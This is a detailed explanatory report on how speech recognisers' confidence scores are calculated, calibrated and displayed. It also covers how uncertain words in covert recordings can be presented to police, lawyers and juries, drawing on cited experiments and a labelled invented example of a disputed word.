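*Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the confidence scores of nine recognisers on 90 three-minute English recordings. The researchers treated every word that scored below a threshold as a suspected error. Depending on the recogniser, 41–55% of the suspected words were wrong, and the method caught 36–64% of the wrong words. The researchers used the correct wording to pick the best threshold for each transcript, so a police force that had to set a threshold in advance would probably get worse results. They also had to exclude 7,489 words that the recognisers had omitted, because an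 omitted word has no score.

Scores can still save a reviewer time. In the Pisets experiments, the 5% of words with the lowest scores included about 35% of the errors, again not counting omissions.

### Alternative transcripts and lattices

A low score does not show what else a word might be. A ranked list of alternative transcripts does, and it provides another way to calculate a score:

score of a word = total probability of the listed sentences that contain it / total probability of all listed sentences

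In the earlier beam-search example, the sentences with "gun", "gum" and "gown" had probabilities of 0.322, 0.240 and 0.040. Dividing each by their total, 0.602, gives scores of 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07.

This calculation treats the list as complete. If the search discarded "gone" at an early step, "gone" scores 0 however well it fits the sound. If all the listed sentences contain "gun" and differ only in some trivial word, "gun" scores 1.

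The lattices that older recognisers built reduce this problem because they hold many more sentences. A word's posterior is its probability given the recording. To calculate it from a lattice, the software adds the probabilities of all the paths through the word, then divides by the total for all paths. *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, which introduced a compact form of lattice called a confusion network, explains that lattices give better estimates of word posteriors than ranked lists do. But a lattice also leaves out words that the search discarded, and Whisper does not build one.

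The probability of a whole transcript is a poor measure of doubt because it falls as the transcript gets longer. If every word has a probability of 0.95, a sentence of 5 words has a probability of 0.77 and one of 50 words has 0.08. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes this bias and the deeper problem that a sequence's probability cannot by itself separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

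A score of 0.5 for a word might reflect irreducible ambiguity, for example because a slamming door covered the word. It might instead reflect a risk of model error, for example because the recogniser's training data contained little speech in the speaker's accent. A better recogniser could help only with the accent.

### Disagreement between transcripts

Software can also transcribe a recording several times, using different recognisers or altered copies of the audio, and compare the transcripts. If k of K transcripts have the same word at the same point, that word's agreement score is k/K.

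Bondarenko and colleagues used seven Russian lectures to compare Whisper's transcript with one from Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, and with Whisper's transcript of the same audio stretched by a third. Neither comparison, nor a combination of the two approaches, was reliably better at finding errors than Whisper's token scores. With only seven recordings, though, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

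Unlike token scores, a comparison of transcripts can reveal some of the words that a recogniser has silently omitted. If Wav2Vec2 outputs words where Whisper outputs nothing, a reviewer knows where to listen. The Pisets figures do not measure this benefit because they exclude missed words.

Agreement between recognisers is weak evidence that a word is right, since two recognisers trained on similar speech may make the same mistake. Agreement between repeated runs of a single recogniser can also hide uncertainty. If "gun" scores 0.53 and "gum" 0.40, a recogniser that always prints the highest-scoring word will print "gun" on every run, and its agreement score will be 1.

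To avoid this, software can draw transcripts at random in proportion to their probabilities. It can then group the transcripts that have the same meaning and calculate the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of transcripts in group g. H is 0 if all the transcripts mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. "I was home" and "I was at home" belong to one group, and "I was not at home" to another. Grouping by meaning suits a court better than counting words, but it requires another language model to judge which sentences mean the same thing.

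*Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compares five measures of uncertainty, including semantic entropy, in language models that accept audio. In tests of hallucination and unanswerable questions, the best measure depended on the model and the test. The models answered questions about audio, so the ranking might differ for transcription.

### Calibration error

Scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that words scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. If a recogniser gives 1,000 words a score of 0.9 and only 700 are right, it is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

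To measure this across a whole test, researchers sort the words into bands by score. They compare each band's accuracy with its average confidence, and weight the difference by the number of words in the band. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of words in band b and N is the total number. Suppose the 1,000 overconfident words belong to a test of 5,000, and the scores of the other 4,000 are accurate. The ECE is then (1,000 / 5,000) × 0.2 = 0.04, which looks small even though the error affects one word in five. Some researchers therefore also report the largest error in any band, here 0.2.

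A low ECE does not guarantee that people can use the scores to find mistakes. If a recogniser scored every word 0.9 and got 90% of them right, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not show which words were more likely to be wrong.

The same confidence score can also mean different things in different products. In the test by Kuhn and colleagues, Google's recogniser and Whisper both had an average confidence of 0.94, but their word error rates were 24% and 8%. Confidence and word error rate are not strictly comparable, because only the latter accounts for omitted words, but the difference between the two error rates is large.

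One remedy is to train a small additional network to predict whether each word is correct. Jia and Van hamme built one that uses only the scores and rankings from the beam search. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for words before and after adding it.

| Test recordings | Ordinary scores | Network trained on similar recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Conversation at dinner parties | 0.108 | 0.034 |
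| Sentences recorded by volunteers | 0.238 | 0.023 |

When Jia and Van hamme trained the network on audiobooks and tested it on the volunteers' sentences, the ECE was 0.186, only slightly better than with ordinary scores. A supplier could therefore report excellent calibration from its own tests but provide misleading scores for a covert recording. The network also uses only the winning transcript, so it cannot detect when another transcript scored almost as well, as happens when "gum" and "gun" both fit the sound.

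### Temperature scaling

A simpler remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the decoder's raw numbers by a constant T before applying the softmax formula:

p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(u)/T)

A value of T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal but keeps their order, so a system can adjust its scores without changing the transcript. Developers choose the T that best fits the scores to the system's accuracy on recordings whose wording is known.

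If two candidates have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1, and scaling changes them to 9^(1/T) to 1. A T of about 2.6 gives odds of 7 to 3, or scores of 0.7 and 0.3, which would correct the overconfidence in the example of 1,000 words. But if the same recogniser's scores are accurate on clear speech, applying that T everywhere would make its scores on clear speech too low.

### Whisper's overconfidence in noise

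In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested whether Whisper's scores fall as they should when noise makes speech harder to recognise. They used a medium-sized English version of the model and 400 test sentences. They mixed each sentence with noise that had the frequencies and rhythm of speech but no words. They did this at 29 levels, from +10 decibels, where the speech has ten times the power of the noise, to −18 decibels, where the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech.

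They called a token overconfident if it was wrong but had a score of at least 0.7. The "after" columns show the effect of a correction they designed.

| Speech level relative to noise | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfident tokens before | Overconfident tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
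| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

In moderate noise, the uncorrected scores still tracked Whisper's accuracy well. Its word error rate began to climb quickly below 0 decibels, but its calibration stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels, because Whisper lowered its scores as it made more mistakes. In the worst noise, more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high scores, so a reviewer who trusted high scores would have missed these errors.

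The correction uses a small network to predict which tokens are overconfident, then applies temperature scaling only to those. It reduced the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 between −18 and −5 decibels, but doubled it between −5 and 0 decibels, where the original scores had been good. A user would need to know roughly how noisy a recording was before deciding whether to trust the correction.

Huo and colleagues used artificial noise, so their results may not carry over to real recordings. The results may also not carry over to newer recognisers. Obvious hallucinations were removed before confidence was measured, so the table does not show how Whisper scores text that it invents outright.

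### Abstention and the RAS metric

Instead of printing a doubtful word with a low score, a recogniser can abstain, which means marking the passage as not transcribable. Word error rate discourages this, so Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a measure called the Reliability-Aware Score that makes an honest gap cheaper than a mistake:

RAS = (C − g) / N

C is the number of correct words, N is the number of words in the reference transcript, and g is the total penalty for errors. Each wrong, omitted or added word adds 1 to g. A placeholder, which may cover several words in a row, adds α for each word it covers, where α is between 0 and 1.

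To set α, the researchers asked 42 people to compare pairs of transcripts with the correct text and choose the more reliable one. In each pair, one transcript contained errors and the other replaced those errors and a few correct words with placeholders. The best fit to 980 judgements was α = 0.506, so a placeholder is penalised about half as much as an error. The following scores use that value and the reference "I was at home".

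| Output | WER | RAS |
|---|---|---|
| He was at home | 25% | 0.50 |
| was at home | 25% | 0.50 |
| [unclear] was at home | 25% | 0.62 |
| I was not at home | 25% | 0.75 |

The transcript with the marked gap scores higher on RAS than those with the wrong word or the silent omission. But RAS, like WER, does not account for meaning. The transcript that reverses the alibi scores highest because it keeps all four original words and adds only one.

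RAS also favours more guessing than a court should accept. If a guess has probability p of being right, it adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to the top of the fraction on average. A placeholder adds −α. Guessing therefore pays whenever:

p > (1 − α) / 2 = 0.247

A system that maximises RAS would print a word to which it assigned only a 30% chance of being right. Even with no penalty for gaps, it would print any word above 50%. To make it abstain below 95%, the penalty for a wrong word would have to be about 29 times as large as it is now. Huang and colleagues say that α should suit the application, but changing α alone cannot produce a threshold that strict.

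The researchers trained Whisper-Tiny, the smallest version of the model, to use placeholders. They first replaced its mistakes with placeholders in the training transcripts, then rewarded it for a high RAS. They also tried simply replacing low-scoring words with placeholders.

| Recordings | Original model | Low-scoring words replaced | Trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.881 |
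| Speech that mixes English and Mandarin | −0.109 | −0.065 | 0.479 |

On audiobooks, the trained model's penalty for errors was about a quarter lower, and it got just as many words right. With white noise as loud as the speech, training raised RAS by 0.27. The large gain on mixed speech came partly from better recognition, since the share of correct words rose from 59% to 74%.

This training teaches a model to mark places where it tends to make mistakes, whether or not a careful listener could make out the words. A placeholder is therefore a reason to have someone listen to the recording, but it doesn't show that the speech is irreducibly ambiguous.

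### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. For an unclear word, it might output "gun or gum" instead of choosing between them. The developer needs a calibration set of recordings with known wording, and then takes these steps:

1. Calculate the recogniser's score for the correct wording of each of the n calibration recordings.
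2. Choose an acceptable risk α, such as 0.1 (a different α from the one in RAS).
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, as the threshold.
4. For a new recording, output every wording that scores at least as high as the threshold.

With 99 calibration recordings and a risk of 0.1, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the new recording is of the same kind as the others, the score of its correct wording is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 100, so the set contains the correct wording at least 90% of the time.

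This guarantee holds even if the recogniser's scores are badly calibrated, though poor scores produce larger sets. It depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new recording with any of the calibration recordings would not change the statistics. A covert recording from a car is not exchangeable with a collection of audiobooks, so the guarantee would not apply to it if the threshold came from audiobooks.

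*Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification* (Ernez, Arnold and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 2,620 clips of clearly read audiobooks. The target was an 80% chance that at least one sentence in the set would have a WER below 2%, which took an average of 29 to 44 sentences per clip, depending on the settings. Few lawyers would find a list that long useful, although many of the sentences may differ only slightly.

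The sets could also contain only sentences that the beam search found. Even in its full lists, which averaged 102 or 312 candidates per clip, the exact sentence appeared for only 82% or 84% of clips. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) shows the same limit for a model that predicts the products of chemical reactions. The right answer was among the five beam-search candidates only 64% of the time, so choosing from those candidates with 95% coverage gave about 0.95 × 0.64 = 61% coverage overall.

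Ernez and colleagues also used conformal prediction to label each word as correct, wrong or uncertain. They aimed for 90% coverage and achieved 91% overall, but coverage was 94% for correct words and only 51% for wrong ones. The method missed about half the errors and still met its guarantee because correct words far outnumbered wrong ones. Setting separate thresholds for the two groups raised coverage of wrong words to 94%, but the method then marked roughly two-thirds of all words as uncertain.

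### Guarantees applied one step at a time

A decoder writes one token at a time, so a developer could apply conformal prediction at each step and keep every continuation above the threshold. Deutschmann and colleagues prove that if each step has coverage of at least 1 − α, a sequence of L steps has coverage of at least:

(1 − α)^L

If each step has a guaranteed coverage of 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.95^10, or about 0.60, over ten steps and to about 0.08 over 50. To guarantee 0.95 over ten steps, each step would need about 0.995 and would have to include many more continuations. A supplier that advertised "95% coverage" without saying whether this applied to each token or to a whole sentence could badly mislead a court.

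*COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the stepwise guarantee weakens as sequences get longer. Its method aims for coverage of the whole sequence and tries to keep uncommon wordings, such as rare names, in the set. The guaranteed coverage approaches the target as calibration data grows, but new data must still be of the same kind as the calibration data.

### Separating the sound from expectation

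All these scores combine evidence from the recording with expectations about language, so a well-calibrated score may reflect little evidence from the sound. Suppose that in a large set of conversations, the word after a certain phrase is "gun" nine times in ten. Software that ignored the audio after that phrase and always wrote "gun" with a score of 0.9 would be perfectly calibrated on those conversations, but its output would give a court no acoustic evidence for "gun" over "gum".

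A conformal guarantee can also hold for predictions made from text alone. In *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction*, Dey, Ding and colleagues (2021) hid words in written sentences and used a language model to produce sets of likely replacements. The sets contained the hidden word as often as intended. The researchers then used the method to suggest words missing from an automatic transcript of a TED talk. Such suggestions would help someone preparing subtitles, but in a criminal case they would list what speakers usually say in such a sentence, regardless of what this speaker said.

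Expectations about language make recognisers more accurate on average. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech to recordings of set sentences, Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of only 12.1%, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had one of 7.4%. They attribute this partly to the systems' knowledge of language. But a juror who reads "gun, 0.9" and then considers how likely the speaker was to mention a gun may count much the same expectation twice.

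In principle, Bayes' rule allows software to remove the expectation. For a fixed recording x and a wording A:

P(x|A) is proportional to P(A|x) / P(A)

*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) describes how developers adapt recognisers to new subjects by estimating P(A), the probability of the wording without the sound, and subtracting its logarithm from the recogniser's score. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) obtains the estimate by setting the acoustic input to the decoder to zero, so only the preceding words influence the next one.

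When there are two possible readings, dividing the recogniser's odds by the odds without sound gives an estimated likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, the odds for "gun" were 1.34 to 1 with the sound and 1.6 to 1 without it, so the ratio is 0.84, which slightly favours "gum". If the estimate of the odds without sound was too high by a factor of two, and should have been 0.8 to 1, the ratio would be 1.7 and the evidence would favour "gun" instead.

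Errors of this kind are plausible. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) warns that the estimate can become unpredictable when the speech differs from the training data. *Beyond Transcription* found that the encoder, meant to represent the sound, also carries expectations about context. Replacing some of its internal signals with those produced by white noise made the transcripts more faithful to the sound. Setting the encoder's output to zero therefore removes some of the expectation along with the sound, so the result is not a clean measure of expectation.

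Another approach is to change the audio and see how much a word's probability falls. Sailor and colleagues, who silenced words in the experiment described earlier, call this fall the acoustic evidence contribution (AEC):

AEC = average over the word's tokens of [log p(token | original audio) − log p(token | altered audio)]

Sailor and colleagues treat AEC and correctness as separate properties. A high AEC does not show that the sound favours one reading over another. If silencing the word halves the probability of both "gun" and "gum", each has an AEC of log 2, or 0.69, but the odds between them stay the same. Comparing the AEC of the two readings would be more informative than reporting either alone. However, they measured AEC only for words known to be correct, so their experiment does not show whether this comparison would work for a questioned utterance.

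Software could already report two confidence scores for a word, such as 0.90 with the sound and 0.88 without it. A reviewer who saw such a small difference would know that the disputed audio had little effect on the score. The evidence does not yet justify presenting the difference to a court as a likelihood ratio, because nobody has shown that these methods can reliably separate the effect of the sound from the effect of context in poor recordings.

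### Calibration when nobody knows the words

Every method of checking scores requires recordings with known wording. As with word error rate, tests must therefore leave out passages like the 69 that the York linguists could not reliably interpret. Scores that were accurate for the rest of the recordings could be far too high for those passages. Using a transcriber's best guess as the truth would not solve this, because the transcriber may be biased towards the same words as the recogniser.

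Developers can create difficult recordings with known wording by adding noise to clear speech, as Huo and colleagues did, or by recording a conversation with a good microphone and a poor one at the same time. They can then measure how often words scored 0.9 are correct in those recordings. That figure would be relevant to a covert recording with similar noise, distance and speakers, but because it is an average over many words, it could not confirm that a score of 0.9 was justified for the one word in dispute.

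## Showing uncertainty to police, lawyers and jurors

Even an accurate confidence score is useful only if readers of the transcript notice and understand it, and the same is true of the brackets and gaps in an expert's transcript. Researchers have tested several of these marks, mostly with discouraging results, but their readers were volunteers and students, not police officers or jurors.

### Gaps and alternative words

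The simplest mark is a timed gap, such as "[unintelligible, 14:32–14:34]". It shows that someone spoke and where to listen, but not why the words are missing. Perhaps nobody could make out any words, two transcribers heard different words, or software suppressed a guess with a low score. A lawyer deciding whether to pay for an expert would want to know which of these happened.

Readers can also infer too much from the absence of a word. In the late 1990s, a defence team asked Fraser to transcribe an extremely indistinct recording, and she returned a transcript with many gaps. She then reviewed an existing transcript in which "heroin" appeared several times and found no phonetic evidence for the word. Her testimony helped the defence win an acquittal. She was troubled that the lawyers had used her finding as a "gotcha", because the speakers could have been discussing drugs without saying "heroin".

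Bracketed alternatives, as in "He put the (gum/gun) away", show which word is in doubt and list the candidates. This helps investigators, because an officer who searches hundreds of transcripts for "gun" will find the passage even if the transcriber preferred "gum". But the brackets do not show how well the sound fits each word, or whether the transcriber considered any others. A reader may assume that the two are equally likely, that the transcriber put the likelier one first, or that no third word is possible.

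Both marks can be lost when lawyers read a transcript aloud, as they often do in England and Wales. A barrister who reaches two words separated by a slash has to pick one or tell the jury that the word is unclear. Unless the parties agree beforehand what the barrister will say, the court may hear only "gun" where the transcript also gives an alternative.

### Coloured and numbered confidence

Software can underline or colour words with low confidence scores, or print the scores themselves. This shows readers which words the recogniser scored lowest, but not what else those words might be or how much of each score came from the sound. Bondarenko and colleagues, whose Pisets system highlights doubtful words, suggest that highlighting lets people correct a transcript quickly without reading all of it. People who work this way would miss any error that the software did not highlight.

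A 2008 experiment suggests that highlighting makes people less likely to find those other errors even when they read the whole text. In *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, Vertanen and Kristensson asked 16 volunteers to dictate short passages of news text and then click on every mistake the recogniser had made. Each volunteer did this with and without red underlining, which was stronger for words with lower confidence scores.

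| Errors | Found without underlining | Found with underlining |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 81% | 84% |
| Errors with scores low enough for visible underlining | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with higher scores | 82% | 71% |

Only the rise from 81% to 92% was statistically significant, so the fall from 82% to 71% may be chance. If both effects are real, they pull in opposite directions. When software marks a share q of all the errors, underlining changes the percentage that people find by:

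11q − 11(1 − q) = 11(2q − 1)

Underlining would therefore help only if the software marked more than half the errors. In the test of nine recognisers described earlier, scores flagged between 36% and 64% of the wrong words, depending on the product. By this rough calculation, underlining would produce anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about three.

A more recent user test is consistent with an effect that small. Kuhn and colleagues asked 36 students and researchers to correct three German transcripts, each from a three-minute recording that Whisper had transcribed with a word error rate of about 6%. Each person corrected one transcript with no underlining, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one with 13–21% underlined. The researchers warned them that underlined words might be right and other words might be wrong. On average, their corrections reduced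 the word error rate by 47% with no underlining, 48% with the lighter underlining and 45% with the heavier, so around half the errors remained in each case.

The lighter underlining did attract attention. The odds that participants changed an error were about 2.6 times as high when it was marked as when it was missed. The heavier underlining had no significant effect on this. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they had begun to ignore it.

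Participants had to make their corrections while the audio played, and they could not replay it. A police reviewer with more time might use the marks better. Kuhn and colleagues think highlighting would be ineffective for such a reviewer too, but they did not test this. Their recordings also had fairly good sound. On a covert recording, half the words might score low enough to be underlined, and readers would have little reason to check one before another.

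Some other results are more encouraging. In *Can confidence scores help users post-editing speech recognizer output?*, Endo, Ward and Terada (2002) highlighted suspect words and added a command that jumped to the next one, and reported from simple experiments that these functions could be valuable. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024), people listened to a computer reading back what it had recognised. Slowing the voice when the recogniser's confidence was low raised the share of errors they detected by a relative 12%. These people already knew what they had said, an advantage that someone checking a stranger's conversation lacks.

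Designers also ask readers which marks they find clear. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compares five ways to mark uncertain words in classroom captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. Such ratings cannot show whether a mark would help anyone find mistakes in evidence, because a clear mark can still be on the wrong words.

Vertanen and Kristensson also found a partial way to mark omitted words, which can't be coloured by confidence because they have no score. Their recogniser produced a confusion network, in which "no word here" is one of the candidates at each point. Where a missing word was plausible, they printed an underlined blank, and they made it wider when the recogniser gave a lower probability that nothing had been said. A police force could ask suppliers for the same feature, but a supplier that uses Whisper would need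 another way to detect omissions, because Whisper does not build a confusion network.

### Text linked to the recording

An on-screen transcript can let the reader click on a passage and hear it. *Confides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design of this kind, developed with analysts from the US Department of Defense. Amazon's speech recogniser supplies the text. Each word has an underline whose strength depends on its confidence score, and the score appears when the analyst points at the word. The analyst can play any segment, replace a word with one of Amazon's alternatives, and see a list of words that sound like a search term. Confides leaves out search-and-replace so that analysts will listen before they change anything.

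Ha and colleagues demonstrated the system on President Nixon's secret White House recordings, which were made with hidden microphones and have poor sound, but did not test it on users. In the demonstration, an imagined analyst wants to know when two pandas were due to arrive from China. A search for "pandas" leads to a passage in which the word has a score of 52% and the recogniser has also written "pan" and "panther". The analyst plays the audio, hears "pandas" and corrects the text, as the design intends.

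The analyst then finds "April 1st" twice in a nearby line, both times with a score of 100%, and accepts the date without playing the audio. The same line has "pans" where the speaker said "pandas". Amazon does not disclose how it calculates the scores, and Ha and colleagues warn users not to treat them as absolute truth. Yet in their demonstration, the analyst skips the audio because the score is high. For the next question, where the pandas would live, the analyst does check a line with scores of 93–100% against the audio because its grammar looks wrong. The transcript lists four cities, but in the audio the pandas would go to a fifth, Washington.

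Linked audio is the most useful addition to any transcript because it lets the reader listen to the evidence itself. Harrington recommends giving jurors an interactive transcript and player, which they could also use during deliberations. With good headphones, they would no longer depend on courtroom loudspeakers.

Playing the audio cannot undo the priming from reading a disputed word, so the screen should show a blank in its place until the listener has heard the recording once, as in the reviewer display suggested earlier.

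### Verbal scales and likelihood ratios

Experts can also describe how strongly the sound supports one reading over another. Forensic organisations have published scales that match ranges of likelihood ratios to set phrases. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) gives two versions based on the European guideline. In the table, A and B stand for the two readings of a disputed word.

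| Likelihood ratio | As a comparison of probabilities | As support for a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | The sound is about equally probable under A and B | No support for either |
| 2 to 10 | Slightly more probable under A | Weak support for A |
| 10 to 100 | More probable under A | Moderate support for A |
| 100 to 1,000 | Appreciably more probable under A | Moderately strong support for A |
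| 1,000 to 10,000 | Much more probable under A | Strong support for A |

The scale's boundaries and phrases are arbitrary, and other scales use different ones. A phrase also doesn't show where in its range the evidence falls, or whether the expert measured anything or relied on judgement. A number looks more exact but can leave out the same information. Lab Manager's *NIST Urges Caution in Use of Courtroom Evidence Presentation Method* reports the US standards institute's warning about likelihood ratios. Supporters of these ratios value them for condensing complicated circumstances into one figure, but a juror who sees only the figure cannot tell which circumstances the expert took into account.

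The review by Morrison and colleagues covers 17 papers on how people understand such statements, mostly about DNA, fingerprints and shoeprints. It concludes that the papers do not show which format is best. Most of the studies found that people gave more weight to stronger evidence. But people may be responding to a single threshold, somewhere between ratios of 100 and 450, and treating all ratios on one side of it much alike.

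Researchers measure how much weight people give evidence by asking for their odds before and after they hear it, then dividing the second by the first. The result is the effective likelihood ratio. Someone who moves from even odds to 8 to 1 has an effective ratio of 8. When experts presented a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio was often below ten, whether they expressed it as a number or a phrase. Part of the gap may come from people doubting that the evidence could be so strong, rather than misunderstanding it.

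People can make a different mistake with weak evidence, and this mistake is the more likely one when speech is unclear. Some people who read that a finding gives "weak or limited" support to a claim take it as evidence against the claim. In one experiment that the review describes, 64% of participants did this when they saw only the phrase, 32% when they also saw the whole scale, and 13% when they saw a number instead. A juror who reads that the sound gives weak support to "gum" might therefore become more confident that the speaker said "gun".

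Numbers can lead readers to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the likelihood ratio for the odds on the conclusion. The listener described earlier began with odds of 99 to 1 for "gun" and heard a recording 1,000 times more probable under "gum". The right conclusion is odds of about 10 to 1 for "gum". A reader who makes this mistake ignores the starting odds and concludes that "gum" is 1,000 times more probable than "gun".

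Explaining likelihood ratios does not seem to help people understand them much. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videos of an expert testifying about a voice comparison. After excluding people whose starting odds made their answers impossible to interpret, they found that 3% of those who heard an explanation gave the ratio exactly its stated weight, against 0.7% of those who did not. The prosecutor's fallacy could explain the answers of 13% of those who heard an explanation and 17% of those who did not, a difference too small to show that the explanation had worked.

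People also weigh the same number differently according to the type of evidence. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) reports that 541 people, each shown either DNA or shoeprint evidence, gave more weight to a given ratio when it concerned DNA. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) reports a survey of 897 mock jurors, who were more sceptical of voice comparison than of fingerprints and gave fewer guilty verdicts when the evidence was voice comparison. This scepticism might not extend to a disputed word, because jurors can listen to the word themselves and believe they have heard it, whereas they cannot compare two voiceprints for themselves.

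### The dispute over rival readings

If experts cannot decide between "gum" and "gun", it seems honest to print both. A transcript with only "gun" hides the dispute, and a juror who never sees "gum" may never think of it. According to Fraser and Kinoshita, Australian courts commonly give jurors two or more versions when the lawyers cannot agree on one, assuming that the jury will choose the best.

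Harrington advises against this because jurors may favour whichever version they read first, which is often the prosecution's. She also finds it contradictory that courts provide a transcript because jurors cannot make out the recording without help, then expect the same jurors to judge from the recording whether the transcript is right.

Those who favour printing both readings can reply that a single reading primes people more strongly because nothing competes with it. Fraser and Kinoshita's crisis-call experiment lends this some support, since nearly all the students who had first accepted the false phrase "I shot the prick" abandoned it when the researchers suggested "I can't breathe".

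But a second suggested reading can just as easily replace a better one. Of the 25 students who saw "I can't breathe" first, 21 accepted it, but about half the group then accepted the false phrase "I shot the prick". Nine of the other 25 had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, and only four still heard it after reading the false phrase. Seeing a second suggestion also didn't restore doubt, as seven students heard no words after the first suggestion and six after the second.

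These students mostly followed the latest suggestion, whereas Harrington expects jurors to favour the first. The experiment does not settle which would happen at a trial, because the students saw the readings one after the other and knew nothing about the case. Jurors might see both on one page and then hear lawyers argue for each. The experiment does suggest that what listeners report depends heavily on what they have just read. Printing both readings shows jurors that a dispute exists, which has some value, but does not help them resolve it.

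### Agreed words and marked gaps

One compromise is to give the parties and their experts every alternative, with the reasons for each. They settle what they can before the trial, and the jury then receives a transcript of the agreed words, with a marked gap for anything still in dispute.

Bain's retrial, in which the jury heard the crisis call without the disputed four seconds, came close to this. Fraser and Kinoshita's results suggest that the officer's version would have influenced the jury even with a more plausible alternative beside it, so they think the judges were right.

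The first stage of their experiment also happens to test a marked gap. Before anyone suggested what the disputed passage said, all 50 students listened with a transcript that gave the words on either side of it and labelled the passage itself "section of interest". None of them heard "I shot the prick". The gap was thus far more effective at protecting them from that phrase than an alternative reading was later.

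Leaving a gap in the transcript might protect jurors less well from "gun" than from "I shot the prick". Almost nobody thinks of "I shot the prick" unaided, but "gun" is an obvious guess for anyone who knows that police found a pistol. If the jury hears the recording, some jurors will fill the gap themselves. The court can prevent this by cutting the word from the audio, but "he put the … away" may still suggest a gun. Alternatively, an expert can explain, without proposing any wording, that nobody can identify the word from the sound and that jurors should not try.

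The arrangement also depends on who settles the disputes. Lawyers and judges can be primed too, so if two lawyers have both read "gun" in the police transcript, their agreement is weak evidence for "gun". A safer rule would be to print a disputed word only if independent transcribers wrote it before seeing any suggestion, or if acoustic measurement strongly favours it. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule in a trial.

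The defence may object that a gap deprives it of an innocent reading. If the defendant testifies that he said "gum", the jury will have heard only that reading, and the prosecution will want to respond. The court could then hardly keep the alternatives from the jury, and an expert would have to explain both. The prosecution may also object, because some gaps will cover real threats and admissions. That loss is unavoidable if the sound does not identify the words. If the evidence strongly favours one reading, the jury should receive that reading, with the expert available for questioning.

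### A full entry for one disputed word

Suppose a hidden microphone in a car recorded a man saying "He put the [unclear word] away." The usual transcript would have a single line: "14:32 Male 1: He put the gun away." The document for the parties could instead include the following entry, in which all the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 min 32.4 s to 14 min 33.6 s in the original file. The disputed word lasts 0.3 seconds. |
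| Speaker | Probably Male 1. Two men in the car have similar accents, and the second transcriber could not tell them apart here. |
| Agreed words | "He put the [one word] away" |
| Readings | "gum" or "gun". The transcribers also considered "gown", but the vowel does not fit. |
| What the audio alone supports | The sound is about equally probable under "gum" and "gun". An engine noise covers the final consonant. The speaker has too few clear words for a reliable numerical ratio. |
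| Context used | None in the first drafts, in which one transcriber wrote "gum" and the other left a gap. Both later learned that police had found a pistol in Male 1's flat. Neither changed the draft. The sentences before and after are unintelligible. |
| Software | Recogniser X, version 3.1, run on the uncompressed file. It printed "gun". Its scores were 0.53 for "gun", 0.40 for "gum" and 0.07 for "gown", and they combine the sound with expectations about wording. The transcribers did not see this output before they finished their drafts. |
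| What would reduce the doubt | A recording from a passenger's phone, video of the speaker's lips, or more clear examples of his "m" and "n". |

The entry describes the strength of the acoustic evidence in words. The ratio of 1.2 in the earlier example falls in the scale's band from 0.5 to 2, so the matching phrase is "about equally probable". None of the 17 papers in the review by Morrison and colleagues tested phrases that compare probabilities this way, so lawyers may misread this one too, but it avoids the word "weak", which misled many people in the experiment on verbal support.

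The software's scores have a separate row because a reader could easily mistake 0.53 for a measurement of the sound. The row for context matters most if the case depends on the word. It shows that only the recogniser produced "gun", and that neither transcriber wrote it even after learning about the pistol. A reader couldn't learn this from the single line, which also attributes the sentence to Male 1 without indicating that the speaker's identity is uncertain.

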